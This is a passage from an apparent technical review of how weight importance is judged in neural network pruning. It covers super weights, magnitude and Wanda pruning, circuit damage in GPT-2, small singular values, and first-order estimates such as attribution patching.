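| Llama-7B | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
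|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Without the super weight | 1,211.11 | 35.1% |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 6.08 | 69.2% |

The super weight is large, though not the largest weight. It matters more than thousands of others that are about as large or larger, which shows that size is a poor guide to the relative importance of large weights. Pruning the smallest half of the weights would leave it in place, so it is not evidence that a tiny weight can be vital. Experiments on small weights and difficult tasks address that question separately.

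Each layer of Llama-7B contains a block of ordinary neurons. The block computes two sets of numbers from its input, multiplies them together in pairs, and passes the products through a matrix called the down projection. The layer then adds the results to a running list of activations, which skip connections carry from layer to layer. In the third layer, one product is far larger than the rest, and the super weight multiplies it to create an enormous activation at one position in the list. The skip connections carry this activation through the rest of the model, where it stays at the same position and nearly the same size, whatever the prompt.

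When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight, this activation shrank by 75%. To test whether this caused the damage, they removed the weight but restored the activation to its original value in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35% to about 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss, but perplexity stayed very high, at 721. The huge activation therefore accounts for only part of the weight's effect. The weight also acts at every other position in the text, where its output is less extreme.

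Without the super weight, the model assigns more probability to common words and punctuation. The probability of "the" roughly doubles, and that of a comma rises about tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81% probability, while the damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9%.

Wanda should rank the super weight very highly because both the weight and its input are outliers. A magnitude score uses only the weight, whose size depends on an arbitrary scale. The block multiplies two sets of numbers together, and each number in one set is just a weighted sum of the inputs. Multiplying the weights for one of these sums by 100, and dividing the matching column of the down projection by 100, would leave the model's outputs unchanged. If that column contained the super weight, the super weight would become 100 times smaller, but removing it would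 do just as much harm.

### Looking for super weights by size

Yu and colleagues located super weights by running a single prompt and looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the down projections. Most of the models they examined had no more than three, and one had six. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) checked whether the locations depend on the prompt. They ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time.

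They then zeroed the weights at the published locations in five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them. In OLMo-1B it went from 13 to 47,951, and in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B it grew beyond what the test could measure. Multiple-choice accuracy sometimes failed to reflect this damage. OLMo-7B's accuracy on one test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, although its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold.

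Subramanian and colleagues instead chose weights by size in five further models, zeroing the two largest in each model's down projections. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2% in every model, and accuracy barely changed.

| Model | Weights chosen by | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | published location | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| Phi-3-mini | published location | 9.48 | 3,543 |
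| Llama-3.2-3B | size | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | size | 12.21 | 12.21 |

The largest weights in the Qwen model have a size of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet they were not essential to the Qwen model, so a large size does not indicate that a weight is critical.

Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that some language models have no super weights, but their experiment cannot establish this. They did not search the five further models for activation spikes, so those models may have super weights that a ranking by size misses.

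### Whether training makes size informative

The argument from weight decay is that training leaves the useless weights small. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues tested this directly in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026). They trained networks to add two numbers from 0 to 30 and give the remainder after division by 31. Networks on this task often show grokking, which means they memorise the training examples first and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. The task suits pruning experiments because researchers know the method the networks learn, which is to represent numbers as angles on a circle and add the angles.

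Whether weight decay sorts the neurons depended on how the optimiser applied the decay. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large its recent gradients have been. With L2 regularisation, the decay is part of the gradient that Adam receives. If a neuron gets only weak gradients from the loss, the decay dominates, and Adam scales it up to a step of normal size, so the neuron's weights shrink quickly. AdamW, a later version, applies the decay separately, so a weak gradient from the loss can still produce a step of normal size and keep the neuron's weights from shrinking.

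With Adam and L2 regularisation, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first layer were nearly unused, meaning that the norm of their outgoing weights was less than a tenth of the average. With AdamW, the norms stayed much closer to equal. In a language model with 30 million parameters, 24% of the ordinary neurons were nearly unused after training with Adam and L2 regularisation, compared with 0.9% with AdamW.

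Sager and colleagues then pruned the first layer in two ways. Norm pruning removes the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first. Greedy pruning tries removing each remaining neuron, removes the one whose absence raises the training error least, and repeats. The table gives the average number of neurons left just before accuracy on new examples fell below 95%.

| Training | Neurons at the start | Left by greedy pruning | Left by norm pruning |
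|---|---|---|---|
| Adam with L2 | 256 | 70 | 88 |
| AdamW | 256 | 77 | 142 |
| Adam with L2 | 2,048 | 73 | 143 |
| Adam with L2, equalised gradients | 2,048 | 171 | 1,692 |
| Decayed gains | 2,048 | 18 | 18 |

The argument from weight decay holds completely in the last row, where each neuron had an extra trainable multiplier, or gain, that was also subject to weight decay. This shrank nearly all the unneeded neurons to almost zero, and pruning by norm did as well as greedy pruning.

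Greedy pruning shows that the two 256-neuron networks needed about the same number of neurons, 70 and 77. But AdamW had not made the unneeded neurons small, so norm pruning could not identify all of them and had to stop at 142.

For the fourth row, Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that all neurons in the layer received gradients of equal length. The outgoing norms became almost identical. Norm pruning then kept 1,692 neurons, nearly ten times as many as greedy pruning, even though the network was as accurate before pruning as the ordinary network of the same width.

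Part of greedy pruning's advantage comes from repeating its tests to account for neurons already removed. Norm pruning cannot benefit from repetition, because removing one neuron does not change the outgoing weights of the others. Removing all 2,048 neurons in a layer by greedy pruning takes about 2 million tests, which is practical here only because the whole task consists of 961 sums.

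## Evidence that small weights carry function

The super weight in Llama-7B is large, so it isn't evidence of whether small weights matter. Researchers test this by removing many small weights together and checking what the network can no longer do. They have done so in a circuit they already understood and on tasks of graded difficulty, and they have also removed the weakest directions in weight matrices.

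### How GPT-2 picks the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of their test sentences. They traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven types:

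- Previous Token heads copy information about each word to the position after it.
- Duplicate Token heads act at the second "John" and pass on the position of the first.
- Induction heads also signal that "John" is a repeat, using what the Previous Token heads left behind.
- Four S-Inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next type away from "John".
- Three Name Mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.
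- Two Negative Name Mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.
- Eight Backup Name Mover heads take over when the Name Movers are missing.

When Wang and colleagues fixed all the other heads at their average outputs, these 26 still produced 87% of the intact model's difference in logits between the two names. They did not look inside the MLP layers, but the task depends on those too. The model could usually still do the task when any one MLP layer after the first was removed, but it failed when all of them were removed together.

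### Pruning GPT-2 by size

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, used this circuit to see what pruning destroys. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of GPT-2's heads or neurons without retraining, choosing either those with the lowest norms or a random set. They scored each head by the norm of its query weights, which help determine where the head attends, and each neuron by the norm of its incoming weights.

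Each model's score is the percentage of 300 test sentences in which it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, so guessing would score about 50%. The intact model scored 94.8% and had a perplexity of 11.5 on children's stories.

| Components removed | Accuracy at 30%, 50%, 70% removed | Perplexity at 30%, 50%, 70% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with the lowest norms | 51.4%, 45.7%, 47.9% | 23, 41, 84 |
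| Random heads | 36.4%, 31.0%, 41.6% | 140, 141, 538 |
| Neurons with the lowest norms | 17.7%, 33.7%, 42.2% | 75, 262, 18,934 |
| Random neurons | 35.6%, 38.2%, 47.9% | 102, 300, 1,126 |

Removing the 30% of heads with the lowest norms took out 10 of the 26 circuit heads, slightly more than the 8 or so that a random choice would remove on average. Removing the lowest-norm 50% took out all 13 Name Mover, Negative Name Mover and Backup Name Mover heads and left the model close to guessing. A random half of the heads would include all 13 only about once in 15,000 draws.

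Even so, at every level of pruning, removing low-norm heads left the model with lower perplexity and higher accuracy on names than removing random heads did. Pruning by a score can therefore select heads that matter less for language in general and still remove the ones that a particular task relies on.

Removing neurons had the opposite result on the naming task. Removing the 30% with the lowest norms left all 26 circuit heads in place, but the model chose the wrong name in more than four out of five sentences. The Name Movers still copied names, but they copied the wrong one. Two of them gave 60 to 65% of their attention to "John" and only 5 to 12% to "Mary". When more neurons were removed, accuracy rose back towards 50% because the misleading signal also faded. Perplexity did not reveal the reversal, since it was 75 for the model missing 30% of its neurons, much better than the 140 for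 the model that had lost 30% of its heads at random.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to the loss of information about names and positions, which the neurons normally supply to the heads. However, in this explanation they write that magnitude pruning removes "the largest MLP neurons", while in describing their method they say it removes the lowest-scoring ones. If it removed the largest, the result is not evidence about small weights. The perplexities suggest that it removed the lowest-scoring neurons, since at 30% and 50% it did less general damage than random pruning, but they are not conclusive.

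The comparison with random pruning has two further weaknesses. First, all the experiments used a single random seed, so each random result comes from one draw and may not be typical. Second, the norm rankings covered the whole model, while random pruning took the same share from every layer. A ranking across the whole model can remove almost all of one layer, and there are signs that this happened. Pruning 30% of neurons by norm made the activations in an early layer so unusual that a tool trained to reconstruct GPT-2's activations had an error of 156, compared with 0.44 for the intact model and 0.69 after random neuron pruning.

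The same twelve models also had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. This task depends mostly on neurons. The intact model scored 94.0%. Removing 30% of the neurons by norm cut the score to 0.2%, compared with 33.8% when neurons were removed at random. For heads, removal by norm again did better than random removal, at 66.1% compared with 49.9%. The pattern therefore holds for a second task, but this isn't an independent check because it used the same pruned models and random draws.

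Both scores also measure only some of the weights that are removed with a head. A head attends where its queries match its keys, so doubling its query weights and biases while halving its key weights and biases would leave its attention unchanged. A low query norm may therefore just reflect how training split the scale between queries and keys. Removing the head also deletes the weights that determine what it copies, and these can be large. The experiment shows that a size score can miss important heads, but not that small weights made those heads important.

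### Restoring small weights in an image classifier

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026), a study of single weights, gives more direct evidence. Zhang first found a circuit for each of 100 classes in DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Each circuit could decide whether an image belonged to its class. Zhang then removed the smallest 70% of the model's weights, without retraining it, and put back only the removed weights that connected parts of a class's circuit.

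Restoring the class's own circuit undid 81% of the damage from pruning, measured as the drop in the log-probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. After pruning by Wanda, restoring the class's own circuit undid 93%. The American alligator class was damaged most. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, then returned to 92% when Zhang restored its circuit.

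The most informative control compared restoring the circuit's weights with restoring other weights from the same layers that had similar scores. For Wanda, restoring the circuit's weights undid 94% of the damage, while restoring the matched weights undid only 8%. For magnitude pruning, the circuit's weights also undid more of the damage than the matched ones in every class. Among weights marked as unimportant, the scores did not distinguish those a class depended on from the rest.

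Zhang restored millions of weights at a time, a few percent of the main weights, so the result does not show that any one small weight is vital. Small weights can have a large effect together. For example, a thousand weights of 0.01, each receiving an input of 1, add 10 to a neuron's sum.

### The Junk DNA hypothesis

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) propose in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* that the small weights in language models contain knowledge needed for difficult tasks. If so, performance should drop sooner on hard tasks than on easy ones as more of these weights are removed. They also argue that fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) cannot fully repair the damage. The title refers to DNA that does not code for proteins, which biologists called "junk" before finding that some of it helps control genes.

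Difficulty has no agreed definition, so they used six.

| What varies | Easier end | Harder end | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for fine-tuning | many | few | RoBERTa-Base |
| Options in a multiple-choice question | 2 | 4 | Vicuna-7B |
| Text supplied with a question | short extract containing the answer | full text, or no text | Vicuna-7B |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 5 | 0 | Vicuna-7B |
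| Gap between human and model scores, as a share of the human score | 17.5% | 60.4% | Vicuna-13B |
| Form of the answer | choosing a letter | stating a fact | Vicuna-7B |

They report that pruning small weights harmed harder tasks more, on all six measures of difficulty. For instance, removing 14% of Vicuna-7B's weights didn't lower its score on exam questions when the prompt included five worked examples, but it did when the prompt included none. SparseGPT and Wanda produced the same pattern, and improved on magnitude pruning mainly for the easier tasks.

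Some of these measures are open to question. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a task on which both people and models do badly would count as easy under the fifth measure. The number of options has a different problem, because they express each loss as a share of the intact model's score. Suppose a model scores 70% with two options and 50% with four. If pruning reduces it to guessing, its scores fall to 50% and 25%, relative losses of 29% and 50%. The loss looks much larger with four options, although the model has lost all ability to do the task in both cases. The tests that vary the supplied text avoid this problem, because the model has to produce the answer itself and guessing would score close to zero.

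### Whether hard tasks fail first under any damage

Hard tasks might suffer first whichever weights are removed. If damage makes a model fail each step 1% of the time, it still completes 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. Showing that small weights are special would require comparing their removal with other damage that hurts easy tasks just as much. None of the pruning methods in the Junk DNA study removes weights at random or starts with the large ones.

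The study's closest thing to a control is a comparison with quantization, which rounds each weight to fit in fewer bits. Quantization affects weights of every size, although coarse rounding also turns many of the smallest ones into zero. Yin and colleagues calculated how consistently performance declined as compression increased. A correlation of 1 means that every increase in compression made performance worse.

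| Test | Pruning | Quantization |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the text supplied | 0.987 | 0.316 |
| 60% of the text | 0.975 | 0.399 |
| All of the text | 0.996 | 0.794 |
| No text | 0.996 | 0.799 |
| 2 options | 1.0 | 0.666 |
| 3 options | 1.0 | 0.799 |
| 4 options | 0.979 | 0.872 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that pruning separates easy from hard tasks but that quantization does not do so convincingly. However, these correlations measure how steadily performance declines, not how much. The quantization correlations also rise with difficulty in both tests, so the harder versions did respond more consistently to coarser rounding. Removing small weights is also not the only change that produces a steady decline. When they kept only the strongest directions of each weight matrix, which changes weights of every size, the correlations were between 0.90 and 0.96.

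Later work on quantization showed more clearly that compression does more harm on harder problems. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), rounding a model with 32 billion weights to 4 bits lowered its score by 4.17 percentage points on competition mathematics and 1.40 on a mixed set of problems, but did not lower it on primary-school problems. The type of compression also matters. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) found that removing half the weights made two reasoning models unusable, while the much larger R1 model still performed well with about 2.5 bits per weight. This comparison is rough because the models were different.

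Two studies support the explanation in terms of steps. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) removed parts of the neuron blocks. Among coding problems that the intact model had solved about equally often, those that needed longer answers nearly always lost more accuracy. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) tested small models that solve puzzles by running the same layers repeatedly. Pruning 25% of a model by magnitude cut the share of mazes it solved from 86.8% to zero, although it still got 86.4% of individual cells right. A smaller model trained to imitate the intact one also solved no mazes, with 87.3% of cells right. That model still had its small weights, so this kind of failure can also come from a general loss of precision on a task where every cell must be correct.

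In *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), question answering collapsed in almost every model after 40 to 50% pruning, while reasoning tasks declined most gradually, so harder tasks do not always fail first. This may fit Yin and colleagues' finding that pruning hurts performance on questions asked without supporting text, since both results suggest that pruning easily damages factual recall.

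*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) raises another difficulty for the idea that small weights store specialised knowledge. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, to check which features survived pruning. When magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest features survived but only 14.6% of the most frequent ones. The same pattern appeared in two other models and with Wanda. If small weights stored specialised knowledge, one might have expected the rare features to disappear first. The result does not refute the hypothesis, because a rare feature need not be one that a difficult task uses.

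### Whether fine-tuning repairs the damage

The fine-tuning experiments in the Junk DNA study test the contents of small weights more directly. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa models in four ways:

- They trained all the weights as usual.
- They kept the small weights at their original values and trained the rest.
- They set the small weights to zero and kept them there.
- They set the small weights to zero but let them grow back during training.

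The two methods that started from the original small weights did better than the two that deleted them, even when the deleted weights could grow back, so the original values were useful. Adjusting those values mattered much less than keeping them. Yin and colleagues could freeze the smallest 90% of the weights without losing accuracy on the simpler tasks, and up to 70% on harder ones.

The claim that the damage is irreversible is stronger than these results allow. Fine-tuning uses far less data than the original training, so it may not be enough to relearn what pruning removed. Han and colleagues removed nearly nine-tenths of AlexNet's weights and retrained it with no loss of accuracy.

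### Small singular values

A layer's weights form a matrix that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into simple pieces:

W = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern of inputs, v, and produces one pattern of outputs, u. Its singular value, σ, is the factor by which it scales the signal. Just as magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, a common way to compress a matrix is to drop the pieces with the smallest singular values. This changes the matrix as little as possible for the number of pieces dropped.

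A small singular value is not the same as a small weight. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Output 2 | 0.9 | 1 |

All four weights are large, but the singular values are 1.9 and 0.1. The strong piece responds to the sum of the inputs and the weak one to the difference between them. Removing the weak piece changes every weight to 0.95. No weight changes by more than 0.05, but the two outputs are now always equal, so later layers can no longer determine which input was larger.

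Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, sorted the singular values of each matrix in a Pythia language model by size and removed a tenth of them at a time. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. But in the matrices that lead into and out of the neuron blocks, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle. The attention output matrices were much less sensitive.

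They then fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, accuracy stayed within the normal variation between five runs, but when they removed them after fine-tuning, it fell sharply. They suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagreed. One group fine-tuned its models before removing small singular values and found them important, while another did not fine-tune and found that removing some of them could even help.

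Staats and colleagues infer that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values, but their experiment has a simpler possible explanation. Fine-tuning can repair the damage if these values are removed beforehand, but not if they are removed afterwards, so the small directions might have been equally useful in both cases. The abstract of the 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* makes the more limited claim that after fine-tuning the smallest tenth of singular values "can be the third most influential part of the spectrum".

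Direct measurements of what fine-tuning changes also count against the stronger claim. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on common-sense questions, which mainly increased its largest singular values. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that singular values changed by at most 0.005, that the changes weren't concentrated among the largest or smallest values, and that restoring the original values barely affected performance. Singular values measure only how strongly each component of a weight matrix amplifies its input, so fine-tuning could still change which patterns the weak components respond to.

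### Why weak directions can decide a prediction

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, explains how a weak direction can matter in the unembedding matrix, which produces a language model's logits. For example, after "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are likely. Raising both logits equally does not affect which word is more likely, but a small change in the difference between them can reverse the order.

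Xu compares two measures of a change in the logits:

D = (1/V) · Σ (δₛ − δₜ)²

F = ½ · Σ pₛ·pₜ·(δₛ − δₜ)²

Here δₛ and δₜ are the changes in the logits of two words, pₛ and pₜ are the words' probabilities, V is the vocabulary size, and the sums run over all pairs of words. D measures how far the logits move, and F approximates how much the prediction changes. If "cup" and "glass" each have probability 0.5, raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives D = 0.02 and F = 0.005. The same change to two very unlikely words also gives D = 0.02, but F is almost zero.

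A direction's singular value counts all words equally, as D does. It can be small because most of the vocabulary hardly varies along that direction, even if the few plausible words differ there. In ten models with 70 million to 8 billion weights, Xu found that the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values contained several times their proportional share of the difference between the two most likely words.

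Xu replaced the component of the model's final activations along these weak directions with its average, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size. The replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, but it changed the model's top choice in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes. In the median document, it raised the loss barely more than the random changes did, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the difference.

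Compression by singular value therefore did worse than removing directions at random. Removing the weakest 20% of directions raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 more than random removal did. Xu also ranked the same directions by their average effect on F, which is the Optimal Brain Damage score applied to directions. Removing the lowest-ranked directions raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 less than random removal did. This ranking needed only one set of calibration documents.

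Other researchers had found that removing the weakest 5 to 15% of these directions hardly affected task accuracy. That need not conflict with Xu's results, since accuracy can stay the same while probabilities shift. Xu also found that size remains a reasonable guide over most of the range. In nine of the ten models, removing the strongest 5% of directions raised the loss at least as much as removing the weakest 5%. The experiments cover a single matrix, where no later layer can compensate for a change, and involve no retraining after the cuts. The explanation has not yet been tested on matrices deeper inside a model.

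## Where the slope of the loss misleads

Unlike magnitude, the first-order Taylor score reflects how later layers use a weight, and rescaling a neuron does not change the score. But if the loss curves as the weight goes to zero, the straight-line prediction can be much too low. This can happen at a minimum of the loss, on flat stretches of a function, and where opposing effects nearly cancel. Averaging over examples can also hide a component's influence, even when the slope for each example is accurate.

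### A zero slope at the minimum

Suppose the loss depends on one weight as (w − 1)². At the minimum, w = 1, the slope 2(w − 1) is 0, so the first-order estimate of the effect of removing the weight is also 0. But setting w to 0 raises the loss from 0 to 1. Stopping training slightly early barely improves the estimate. At w = 0.99, the slope is −0.02 and the estimate is 0.0198, about a fiftieth of the true effect.

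At a minimum, the loss is flat in every direction, so a first-order score based on the average slope is zero for every weight. If training has converged, as Le Cun and colleagues assumed, the average slope therefore contains no information about which weights matter. Their curvature score correctly gives 1 in this example.

### Averaging before or after the absolute value

Molchanov and colleagues replied in 2016 that the first-order term tends to zero only on average. Individual examples can still have steep slopes with opposite signs. If two examples have losses ½(w − 2)² and ½w², their average loss is lowest at w = 1, where the individual slopes are −1 and 1.

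| | Slope at w = 1 | Loss at w = 1 | Loss at w = 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | +1.5 |
| Example 2 | +1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

Averaging the slopes and then taking the absolute value gives a score of 0. Taking |g·w| for each example and then averaging gives 1, which shows that the weight matters. This score is the average size of the change in loss, while the average signed change is 0.5.

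The score then measures how much the slope varies from one example to the next. If g·w follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the average of |g·w| is about 0.8 times its standard deviation. In 2019 Molchanov and colleagues explained why this variation should be informative. They squared the first-order term instead of taking its absolute value, and showed that the average of the squares is an entry of the Fisher information matrix. When the loss is the negative log probability of the right answer, and the model's probabilities are accurate, the Fisher information equals the curvature of the loss. In the example, the average squared slope and the curvature are both 1.

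Under those conditions, the average of (g·w)² is h·w², which is twice the Optimal Brain Damage score and ranks the weights identically. The two approaches therefore differ less than they seem to. At a minimum of the loss, the average slope is zero and can't distinguish between weights, but the slopes on individual examples can recover the curvature that Optimal Brain Damage computes directly.

In the 2016 experiments, the first-order score did better than Optimal Brain Damage on some networks but not on all. Molchanov and colleagues compared each score's ranking of feature maps with the ranking by exact removal. For VGG-16 retrained to recognise bird species, the average rank correlation within a layer was 0.73 for the first-order score and 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage. For AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, both scores reached 0.58. When they ranked AlexNet's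 feature maps across all layers together, the correlation was 0.72 for Optimal Brain Damage and 0.55 for the first-order score, even after they had rescaled the first-order scores to make layers comparable. They measured importance as the absolute change in loss, which suits a score that ignores the sign.

Molchanov and colleagues also object that Optimal Brain Damage assumes every removal raises the loss. Training on small batches of data need not end at a true minimum, and they note that removing some neurons lowers the loss. In earlier measurements on VGG-16, they had found feature maps whose removal did this.

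The order of averaging depends partly on what the software computes. Each example has its own activations, so one backward pass can provide their slopes separately for each example. For weights, backpropagation normally averages the slopes over a whole batch. The 2019 method squares these averages, using batches of 256 images for ImageNet. If the slopes vary independently around zero, averaging 256 of them shrinks their typical size by a factor of 16. This happens to every weight, so the ranking can stay the same, but the scores no longer estimate how much removing a weight changes the loss. When the method added up g·w over a large group of weights before squaring, Molchanov and colleagues found that the result had a very low correlation with the group's true importance. They attributed this to average slopes approaching zero.

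Their reply to Le Cun and colleagues also works only if the slopes for individual examples are not all zero. If both examples had the loss (w − 1)², both slopes would be zero at w = 1, and changing the order of averaging would not help. The VGG-16 network came close to this, with a training loss of only 0.0046, but small slopes can still produce a useful ranking.

The slope can be exactly zero when researchers use KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, to compare a language model's predictions before and after they change a component. For the unchanged model, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, on every example. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that its gradient is also zero there, so a first-order score computed on the unchanged model is 0 for every component.

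### Saturation

A slope can also be close to zero because a function inside the network has flattened out. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At an input of 8, its output is 0.9997 and its slope is 0.000335. If the input is removed by setting it to 0, the first-order estimate of the drop in output is 8 × 0.000335 = 0.0027. The output actually falls to 0.5, a drop about 186 times as large. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate only to 0.013, because the function is also nearly straight at that point.

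With ReLUs, the slope can be exactly zero even for an input that affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, although changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. They argue that if changing a single input changes the output, a method for measuring the importance of inputs must give that input a nonzero score. The gradient does not meet this requirement, which they call sensitivity.

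Attention heads contain a function that saturates in the same way. To decide where to attend, a head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each position it can attend to. Each comparison gives a number s, and the softmax function turns these numbers into attention weights that add up to 1:

Aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

If only one key changes, the attention weight on its position is a sigmoid function of its attention score s, shifted by an amount that depends on the other positions. With two positions and scores s₁ = 8 and s₂ = 0, the head gives the first position a weight of 0.9997. Replacing the first key with one that makes s₁ = 0 lowers the weight to 0.5, but the slope at s₁ = 8 predicts a drop of only 0.0027. The sigmoid flattens as the weight approaches 1, so the slope becomes a worse guide to the importance of the query and key that produced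 it.

### Attribution patching

Interpretability researchers meet this problem in attribution patching, the first-order estimate of activation patching. Let a(x) be a component's activation on a clean prompt x, on which the model shows some behaviour, and a(x′) its activation on a second prompt x′. Patching a(x′) into the clean run changes the loss L by approximately

(a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂L/∂a

with the slope taken from the clean run. Attribution patching requires one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, which together give an estimate for every component.

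Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words and word fragments) in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model. Patching them all exactly would take one run per activation. They propose using attribution patching as a first filter, then patching the components with the highest estimates to check them. Overestimating a component wastes one run, but underestimating it is more serious because the researcher may never test it.

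They also take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over pairs of prompts, because they found that the measured effects themselves often cancel between pairs. In such cases, a low average correctly describes a component's effect on the average loss but hides its effect on individual answers.

### Missed queries and keys in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching to find out what attribution patching misses. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. In one test, the clean prompt names the city of Barcelona and the model has to supply the country. The second prompt is about Beijing and China. The researchers treated each head's query, key, value (the information it copies) and output as separate components at each position in the prompt.

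In Pythia-12B, many components with large measured effects ranked low in the estimates, and queries and keys were especially common among them. Replacing many of the missed queries and keys changed the attention weights considerably, which suggests that saturation caused the low estimates.

Their correction calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses a straight line only for what happens afterwards:

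(A_patched − A_clean) · ∂L/∂A

Suppose the loss in the two-position example rises by 2 for each unit of attention the first position loses. The original method predicts a rise of 2 × 0.0027 = 0.0054, while the corrected one predicts 2 × 0.50 = 1. In the Barcelona test, the corrected method missed far fewer components.

With a shortcut for the keys, correcting all the queries and keys also takes less computation than two forward passes. Without it, the calculation for the keys would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, because each key can affect the attention from many positions. The shortcut uses the fact that changing one key leaves the other positions' attention weights in the same proportions to one another, and it makes the time proportional to the square of the length.

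Kramár and colleagues reduce the same problem in ordinary neurons by scoring each neuron's output instead of the sum that enters its activation function. This removes the activation function's curvature as a source of error in the slope-based estimate. Neither change helps with functions that saturate later in the network.

### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A transformer component affects the prediction directly, because skip connections carry its output to the final layer, and indirectly, because the outputs of later layers depend on it. These two effects can oppose each other. In GPT-2, for example, Backup Name Mover heads take over when Name Mover heads are removed.

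Suppose patching a component has a direct effect of +1.0 on the loss and an indirect effect of −0.9, for a total of +0.1. If the linear estimate gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. If it instead understates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.19, which is also wrong but at least leads the researcher to check the component.

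Kramár and colleagues propose a remedy called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each pass sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which removes every route through that layer. GradDrop then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

If the component is in the first of five layers and its whole indirect effect runs through the fourth, dropping the fourth layer gives an estimate of 1.0. Dropping the second, third or fifth gives 0.01, and dropping the component's own layer gives 0. The score is (1.0 + 3 × 0.01) / 4, or about 0.26. This overestimates the true effect of 0.1, but the component no longer looks negligible.

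The evidence that cancellation causes these errors is limited. Of the neurons that GradDrop recovered in Pythia-12B, the three missed most badly had direct effects 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the size of their total effects. The median ratio among all neurons with a direct connection to the output was 0.77. The first two of the three neurons fit the explanation well, but the third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

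GradDrop needs up to one extra backward pass per layer, although reusing intermediate results nearly halves this. It helps less when researchers average over many pairs of prompts, because a component whose effects cancel on one pair is often detected on another. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full method, which they call AtP\*, mainly for single pairs. For many pairs, they suggest correcting only the queries and keys, and using plain attribution patching for neurons.

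AtP\* can still miss components, so its paper adds a check that patches random subsets of the low-scoring components and compares the subsets that include a given component with those that do not. A statistical test then puts an upper limit on the effect that AtP\* could have missed. The check assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up.

They treat exact patching from a second prompt into the clean run as the ground truth. When they instead patched from the clean prompt into the second one, AtP\* did notably worse on the name task, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

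### Integrated gradients

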